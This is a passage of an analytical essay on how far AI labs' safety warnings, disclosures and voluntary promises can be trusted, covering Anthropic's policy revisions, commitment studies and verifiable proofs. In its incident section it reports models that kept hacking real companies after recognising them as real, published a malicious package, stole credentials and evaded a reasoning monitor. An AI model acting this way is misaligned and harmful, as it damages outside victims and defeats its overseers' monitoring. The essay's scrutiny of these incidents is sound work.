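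What the law requires also matters. A lab may give up nothing by supporting a rule that would mainly hurt its competitors. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one is therefore a better signal than the parts of his plan that large companies can meet easily.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity when he resigned from OpenAI. This is strong evidence that he was sincere, since he would have had little reason to take that risk over a danger he thought imaginary. But a departing employee may also gain attention or a new career, as Jacob Coxon's thread shows, and outsiders rarely know what someone gave up. A lab can't claim credit for these sacrifices, because people who leave in protest are often saying both that the danger is real and that their employer is handling it badly. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* risked much less, since some of their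 own leaders signed it too.

The Pentagon publicly penalized Anthropic for refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had received that label, according to The Next Web. Anthropic may have recovered some of its losses, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps after the dispute, as the writer Jooyeol Kim notes, citing The Guardian. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, so the refusal remains good evidence that it will sometimes give up business for a principle. But Spence observed that a trait can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, and refusing to help with surveillance is very little evidence of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

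### Labs that reported their own break-ins

Between July and October 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had got into real outside systems. OpenAI was first, disclosing the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three more cases, which it described nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

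In each case Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text, and had told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misconfiguration at a partner company. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and, in four runs, took credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows. Each time, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. The model stole credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, and used them to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

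Some people suspected that even this disclosure was marketing. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta parodied Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A model that can break into companies does sound powerful, but Anthropic said that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which does little to advertise their skill. Anthropic also told the victims and the PyPI team about the intrusions, and they could have contradicted the story if it were invented. None of the affected organisations had noticed them, so Anthropic might have been able to say nothing publicly.

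The July report's explanation of the incidents was easier to doubt than the events themselves, because it favoured Anthropic. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, stressed that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment while its own had used an open path, and noted that its newest model had behaved best. McKerchar, an outsider who works in security at Sophos, gave a similar reading in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He saw both labs' incidents mainly as failures to contain a test, to which long-established security practices still applied.

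On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of its explanation. It now judged that the models had been misaligned, both in interpreting evidence to suit the task and in pursuing the task recklessly. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same outputs without the earlier context. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

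The September assessment contained other unflattering findings. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth break-in, from January. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. In a recreation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

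This is among the more convincing things Anthropic has said about its models, because a company that wanted only to look powerful or careful would have had little reason to publish it. It still served one of the company's goals, since Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing models in the post as a reason to support slower AI development. A skeptic can therefore accept the facts and still treat the policy conclusion as lobbying.

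Other labs had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

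An economic argument about product quality helps explain why one confession may lead to others. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning that buyers assume the worst about a firm that says nothing, so any firm whose product is better than the worst will disclose its quality. Once OpenAI had confessed, silence from other labs looked suspicious. Later confessions were therefore less of a sacrifice than the first and are weaker evidence of a lab's character, although the facts in them may be just as reliable.

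The argument works only if the silent firm knows the truth. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The admission was embarrassing and probably honest, but late. A lab that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, may be hiding them, or may not have looked for them.

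### What competitors make of a warning

A lab's competitors can often judge its evidence better than the public can, but they have their own reasons to doubt it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, considers two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab suspects that its rival is exaggerating to slow it down, the two don't act together, even when there is strong evidence of imminent danger. The labs also set their thresholds for acting too high because they fear falling behind.

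In this model, a lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares. Suppose a lab publishes three alarming test results. They are worrying if it ran only those three tests, but if it ran 20, and each had a 15% chance of looking alarming by accident, three is the average number to expect when nothing is wrong. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran can't tell these cases apart. Labs can reduce this problem by publishing negative results alongside the alarming ones, as Anthropic did when it reported that Mythos Preview failed to attack the Linux kernel remotely.

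The model also implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. OpenAI's models were not far behind Mythos Preview at hacking, so it could judge Anthropic's claims better than a developer with only weaker models could. Unfortunately, a rival that can verify a danger will probably soon be able to create it, which leaves little time to act on the warning when it is most credible.

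A believable warning can also backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a lab that has found a danger and can publish proof that everyone accepts. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival also infers from the proof that the lab may be ahead, and may speed up its own research. This hurts advanced labs more than others because they have a lead to lose, so they keep quiet more often, even with identical evidence.

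Ding illustrates the trade-off with hypothetical numbers. When the private return to reporting is 4 units, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of other labs, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. On balance, the warnings slightly reduce the risk of an accident. If outside rewards raise the return to 7, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings increase the risk.

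Ding proves that if a lab gains nothing from a warning except a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too, its willingness to bear the costs shows that the warning does more good than harm. This no longer follows if the lab also gains publicity, so the accusation of marketing matters even when the warning is true. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", but Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

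Ding's model supports letting labs report dangers confidentially to the people who can defend against them, while still allowing public warnings. In the example with a return of 4, when labs have such a channel, the chance that a public warning spurs the rival falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Anthropic did something similar by privately sending details of unrepaired flaws to the people who could fix them, though it announced its AI model publicly at the same time. A fully confidential report would have given competitors less to react to, but the public would have had no warning to evaluate.

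## Have the labs kept their safety promises?

A lab's warning often comes with a promise about what the lab will do if the danger grows. Outsiders can rarely test the warning, but they can sometimes check whether the lab kept the promise, which helps them judge how far to trust its next statement.

Suppose a reliable lab keeps 95% of its difficult promises and an opportunistic lab keeps half (these numbers are invented). A reader who thinks a lab is equally likely to be either would expect it to keep its first difficult promise with 73% probability. After it keeps three, the reader would be 87% sure that the lab is reliable and would put the probability that it keeps the fourth at 89%. If the lab had broken its first promise instead, the probability for the second would be only 54%. Easy promises don't help the reader tell which kind of lab it is, because both kinds keep them.

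If the lab can rewrite its promises, and the reader sees a 30% chance that it will change the fourth one before having to act on it, the 89% falls to 62%. A count of broken promises would not include such a change, because the lab would not have broken the promise.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. Nine more had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

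OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The average was 53%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes work out to 17%. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The best result, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but companies that made no such models got those points automatically. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

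A zero in this study means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores could also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some promises, such as "advancing AI safety research", were so vague that they would be hard to break.

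### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

The labs' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they push OpenAI's leaders to act. Leaders can't avoid a "demand" but can refuse a "request", and weaker provisions only encourage or allow an action.

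One analysis found that OpenAI's safety framework contains requests but no demands. These include a request that OpenAI test its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can choose whether to test for most of the 24 categories in a large database of AI risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

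The study's method partly explains the lack of demands. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is just a PDF file, which nobody has to obey, but that is true of every voluntary policy. OpenAI's other safety policies may also cover some of the missing risks. The finding about the chief executive matters more, because OpenAI could have given its advisers or its board a veto.

### Do the test results support the conclusions?

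Most frameworks depend on tests. If a lab promises extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the promise is only as reliable as the lab's judgment that a model can't do so yet. In 2025, labs often published test results and judgments with little reasoning to connect them.

OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain what result would have led it to conclude that a model could give such help. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons-related abilities, but it published scores only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

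Some tests also made models look weaker than they were, which can happen when testers give a model poor tools or too few attempts. On one set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, although METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from it. Google DeepMind raised one score from about 0.15 to 0.72 by allowing for several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the success rate on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

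These errors all made the models look less dangerous, so they fit badly with the theory that labs exaggerate danger to advertise their models. They fit better with a suspicion that labs warn freely about AI in general but are slow to conclude that a particular model has crossed a risk threshold, because that conclusion is expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's framework, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

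There has been some improvement since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. Anthropic now promises to explain in regular reports why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. But more tests and longer explanations don't guarantee sound conclusions, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 comparison across the labs. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had missed the severe misalignment behind its models' break-ins.

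### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company later described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI). The policy listed capability levels and the protections each required. If a model was going to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

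Anthropic kept an important part of this promise. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model wouldn't help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the next level of protection, which included filters on dangerous requests. Karnofsky believes the policy made those filters harder to bypass, because it got many busy departments to work on the same goal.

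Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In the original policy, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its own protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote and that many people took the promise to be binding anyway. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

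Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. It turned the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it "cannot commit to following" by itself. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, and Anthropic itself decides whether either exists. Both involve AI powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but Anthropic can't yet match them.

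The company also added a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports can cover models that it uses only internally, which system cards often leave out.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped training models while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

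Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. It seemed to require security that could withstand the best-funded governments, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, potentially for years. He also expected a long period in which a lab could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. A company that paused alone then would seem to be raising a false alarm. His example was the safeguards Anthropic activated in 2025. More than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

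Critics saw commercial motives. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer served the company's interests, and was showing that it was "open for business". Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They valued the new reports, but warned that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would never cause as much alarm as a pause, and that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

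### Did Anthropic learn something new?

A lab that could never revise its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. In 2023 nobody had tried to run a company under such a policy, and by trying, Anthropic learned which protections it could build, how much work they took, and how a severe penalty for finding danger could discourage people from finding it. This is a good defence of changing the security targets and the thresholds.

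This defence is weaker for dropping the pause, because Anthropic cites competition as the reason in its policy, and that problem was familiar from the start. When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it already discussed what a careful company should do if others rushed ahead. Karnofsky also writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

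Anthropic withdrew the promise as it was becoming likely to matter. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, thought that waiting until the last moment would look worse, and he is probably right. But a reader could accept all his reasons and still expect Anthropic to revise its other promises when they become hard to keep.

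Anthropic may still slow down without the promise. In November 2026 it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, although no promise required one.

### Changes that the announcements left out

Anthropic gave its reasons for the February revision on the day it took effect, so readers had no advance notice. They also didn't get a full list of the changes, which is normal.

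In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

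Elon Musk's company xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other companies' eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Those companies clearly announced 36% of the changes, mentioned 34% only in general terms and did not mention the remaining 30%.

Google DeepMind's safety policy had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The revised policy dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's policy had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version contained only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change among the 12 it listed.

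About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Companies may have learned from experience that their first drafts were too ambitious, so weakening old promises doesn't prove bad faith. But that doesn't explain why they were less open about weakenings, leaving out or blurring 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but suggests that the people who write the announcements may be keen on what they have added.

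Anthropic's February revision contained 86 material changes. The company's account of the revision omitted 27 of them and mentioned another 31 only in general terms. One of the omitted changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. It has published them for five revisions, but not for the February revision, which was its largest.

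In this study, Claude models did the initial coding and the reliability checks. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The checks disagreed mainly over whether an announcement described a change clearly or only in general terms, so the figure for changes that companies left out entirely (30%) is more reliable than the figure for those they described vaguely (34%). Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the companies studied, which is a potential conflict of interest, although the results do not make the company look good.

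Existing law does little about these omissions. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification need not list every commitment that the change affected. Zhu therefore wants the law to require a complete list with the direction of each change.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe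 AI company".

The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. More unusually, they included people from opposing sides of the argument over AI risk, such as Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the AI Impacts survey because he found it slanted towards doom. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the following evening, and the organisers' newsletter, AISN #86, counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

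Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin (2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) that coalition members "disagree on almost everything". They could agree on this statement partly because they can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who believes Anthropic's warnings can condemn it for building the technology anyway, and a skeptic can condemn it for using the warnings as a brand.

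The accusation that labs quietly weakened their pledges is partly right. Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, with pages of explanation, and the Center for AI Safety's announcement cited that change. But many smaller changes in the same revision went unmentioned. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately lends some support to the accusation of self-serving lobbying, though the company's public proposals in late November went much further.

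The statement judges Anthropic by its own claims because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Anthropic does fairly well compared with other developers. It came second on the White House commitments, and its redlines make many of its changes easier to find than other companies'. Other labs have retreated too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement, so its index is not a neutral source on Anthropic. Some other signatories had commercial interests, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

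Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement directly. In an essay 12 days later, Amodei addressed part of the complaint by calling for a law that would let the government stop a training run. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that says it can't safely stop alone should push hard for rules that bind everyone. Amodei did that in the essay, although he left Anthropic free to keep building in the meantime.

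### Which promises can outsiders check?

A promise is easier to check if it has a deadline or a measurable threshold, and if someone other than the lab can tell whether the lab has met it.

| Promise | Deadline or threshold | Who can tell whether the company complied |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: advance AI safety research | None | Nobody, because almost any research would count |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if protections aren't ready | Listed capability levels | Mostly Anthropic, which ran the tests |
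| Anthropic, 2026: publish Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Any reader |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay a very powerful model if well ahead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor is close | Mostly Anthropic |
| SB 53: publish a changed framework with a justification | Within 30 days | Any reader who notices the change |

The most important promises, those about stopping, are harder to check than promises to publish documents. A numerical threshold helps only if people agree on how to measure it. Anthropic set one at two years of AI progress in one year, but AI progress has no standard unit, and the company decides when a model has reached the threshold.

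A promise about stopping therefore needs a named judge. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway. An outside firm will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. An outside judge would be more convincing if the lab couldn't control what the judge saw or published.

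Penalties are rarer still. The White House commitments carried none, and Anthropic's policy sets none for the company. Karnofsky thinks public embarrassment, annoyed managers and bad performance reviews can still get things done. That seems plausible for an overdue security project, but much less so for a decision to hold back a model worth billions of dollars. A law or a contract could impose a penalty the lab can't waive.

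Outsiders also need to know what the promise was. Zhu found nine cases in which companies had replaced a framework file without giving it a new version label. Two of the replacements made material changes. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, which lists the changes across four versions, but it has withdrawn the three older texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

A lab could make its promises more credible without giving up the right to revise them. It could publish any change that weakens them 90 days before it takes effect, list every commitment affected, and keep the old rules for models already in training. In the example at the start, if these steps lowered the reader's estimated chance of a rewrite from 30% to 5%, the reader's confidence in the fourth promise would rise from 62% to 85%.

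## What can a lab prove without asking to be trusted?

Anyone with a computer can check some claims, no matter who makes them or why. For example, a lab can prove that it wrote a report before a given date, or that it has solved a particular puzzle. Such proofs often cover less than the lab's announcement does, so it helps to know exactly what each one establishes.

### How a hash commitment works

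When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published hash commitments for its reports on unfixed flaws. These let the company keep the reports secret but prevent it from changing them unnoticed.

To make a commitment, a lab writes its report and adds a long random string. It runs the whole text through a hash function, a public formula that turns a document of any length into a short code, and publishes only the code. Once developers have repaired the flaw, the lab publishes the report and the random string, and anyone can run them through the same function. If the result matches the earlier code, the lab has revealed its original text. Changing a single comma would give a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces the same code.

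The random string prevents an attacker from guessing what a report says. Suppose a report were one standard sentence naming a project and a severity level. With 10,000 plausible projects and four levels, there would be only 40,000 possible sentences, and a laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the match. Adding the string makes this infeasible, because the attacker would have to guess the string too. It matters most for short reports, since long technical ones are already hard to guess.

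A match proves that the text hasn't changed since the lab published the code. It doesn't prove that the finding is true or serious, because a hash function works equally well on a mistaken report. It also doesn't prove that the lab has disclosed its failures. A lab could publish codes for two reports, one concluding that its model can break into a certain system and one concluding that it can't, and later release only the report that turned out to be right. Readers could catch this only by noticing that the lab never released a report for the other code.

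### What is in Anthropic's ledger

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 such codes, each for a finding that the company had reported or planned to report. An entry shows only the code and a date until Anthropic tells the maintainer about the finding, after which it also shows severity ratings and when the model found the flaw. The project's name and the type of bug appear when the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the code and date stay on the page, marked as withdrawn. This is good practice because readers can count the withdrawals, even if they never learn what was in them.

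The dates are weaker evidence than the codes. Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. An entry dated 1 May could therefore have a code that Anthropic created in June. To prove that a code existed by a given date, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else had saved by then. Anthropic could fix this by sending each new batch of codes to an independent timestamping service, but the dashboard doesn't mention a timestamping service or a random string.

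The dashboard also gives a full count of what happened to the findings. The numbers come from Anthropic, but different people made the judgments behind them:

| Stage | Findings | Whose judgment it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Six security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Judged valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | The same firms |
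| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms for 1,862, Anthropic for the other 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

The 94.2% applies to about one candidate in six. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample, and the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. "Valid" is also defined broadly enough to include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because the project doesn't try to defend against that kind of threat.

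Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic reported, it sent 3,225, nearly two-thirds, directly to maintainers without the firms' check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Anthropic acknowledges that these may include false positives, so the total is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

The 629 patches are the best evidence in the table, because a developer outside Anthropic thought each problem was worth fixing, and anyone can read the change in the open source code. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure than its "true positive" rate, though a slow one. Patches made up about 12% of the reported findings in November, up from 6% in May.

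The ledger also shows how a lab's commitments can be honest and still make its results look better than they are. Outside firms had reviewed 1,868 of the findings in it. Of those that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms also rated about 96% high or critical. In Anthropic's May update, the figure was about 69% of the valid findings. Claude's judgment may have improved, but the choice of findings could explain much of the rise. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first, so a finding that the firms downgraded is less likely to appear. More than 30,000 candidates have no entry.

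Even within the ledger, Claude tended to overrate the flaws it considered worst. The firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings, or 56%, although they and Claude agreed exactly on 88% of all the findings.

### What curl made of 45 reports

Three days after that count, Anthropic sent the curl project an email headed "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, had enrolled the project in late October in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open source projects for security problems. Daniel Stenberg's team had accepted only one of five findings from the May scan, and now had 45 more to judge.

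Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five of the 45 reports (11%) as vulnerabilities. It rated all five low in severity, including one that Anthropic's analysis had rated medium. It classed another 36 as plain bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, because it recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

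So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described real problems. That is close to the 94.2% that the outside firms found valid across all projects, but curl accepted only 11% of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities. Much of the gap comes from what counts as a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its requirements for the lowest severity level, so it now treats far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs more often. Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, the category that curl had just narrowed.

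Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The stricter rules probably don't explain everything, since plain bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year. The label also matters to the maintainers who receive the reports. Curl's maintainers worked hard for days to reach 45 verdicts, mostly on problems no user had ever run into, and had to write most of the fixes themselves. Eleven of the problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them, and he thought the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

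This is one project, and an unusual one, since other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Another team might also classify some bugs and vulnerabilities differently. For both reasons, the 11% can't be used to estimate how many of Anthropic's 5,087 reports matter. But Stenberg posted every report as a public issue, so readers can check his verdicts instead of taking his word for them.

### Who chose the seeds?

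Results that are hard to find but easy to check require the least trust. In October 2026, Anthropic published such a result about the elliptic curves that computers use to sign messages and agree on secret keys.

The US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of these curves in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a "seed" for each one, a 160-bit number that determined part of the curve's equation, but did not explain where the seeds came from. This made some people suspicious, because an agency that tried enough seeds might find a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023 without leaving a record of the sentence. That year the cryptography engineer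 Filippo Valsorda and several backers offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original sentences, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity, as described in his *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

A ten-person team at Anthropic claimed the prize with a different answer, which involved no joke. Somebody had fed the time on a computer's clock into drand48, an ordinary random number generator, and taken its output 20 bytes at a time. The program tested each piece as a seed and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. For the P-256 curve, the clock had read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

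In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting the procedure in another programming language to verify the claim. The code is public, so anyone can run it and check that it produces NIST's seeds. The match can't be luck, because there are more than 10^48 possible seeds. Somebody who tried 10,000 seeds every second throughout 1997 and 1998 would have tested about 630 billion, and the chance of hitting P-256's by accident would have been less than one in 10^36.

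The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or 2^70 possible choices. Valsorda calculates that someone free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it, would have had barely 30 bits, which is about a trillion times fewer choices. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain, which is still unexplained, and the allowance of 16 seeds is meant to cover that.

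Running the code confirms where the seeds came from, but not how Anthropic found out. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the theory about a sentence, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The code would produce the same seeds even if ten cryptographers had worked on the problem for a month. Valsorda's bounty helps a little, because an outsider had set the problem three years earlier and nobody had solved it, so Anthropic can't have invented its difficulty. But Anthropic chose which success to announce, and outsiders don't know how many other old puzzles the model failed to solve.

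Cryptography may eventually close part of this gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. This could also help researchers who can't tell which version of a hosted model they are testing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the current overhead at 70 to 95 times, so proving half an hour of a model's work could take as much computing as 35 to 48 hours of ordinary use. A proof that a model wrote an answer also wouldn't show how many failed attempts came before it.

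### Attacks that anyone can run, and proofs that a machine can check

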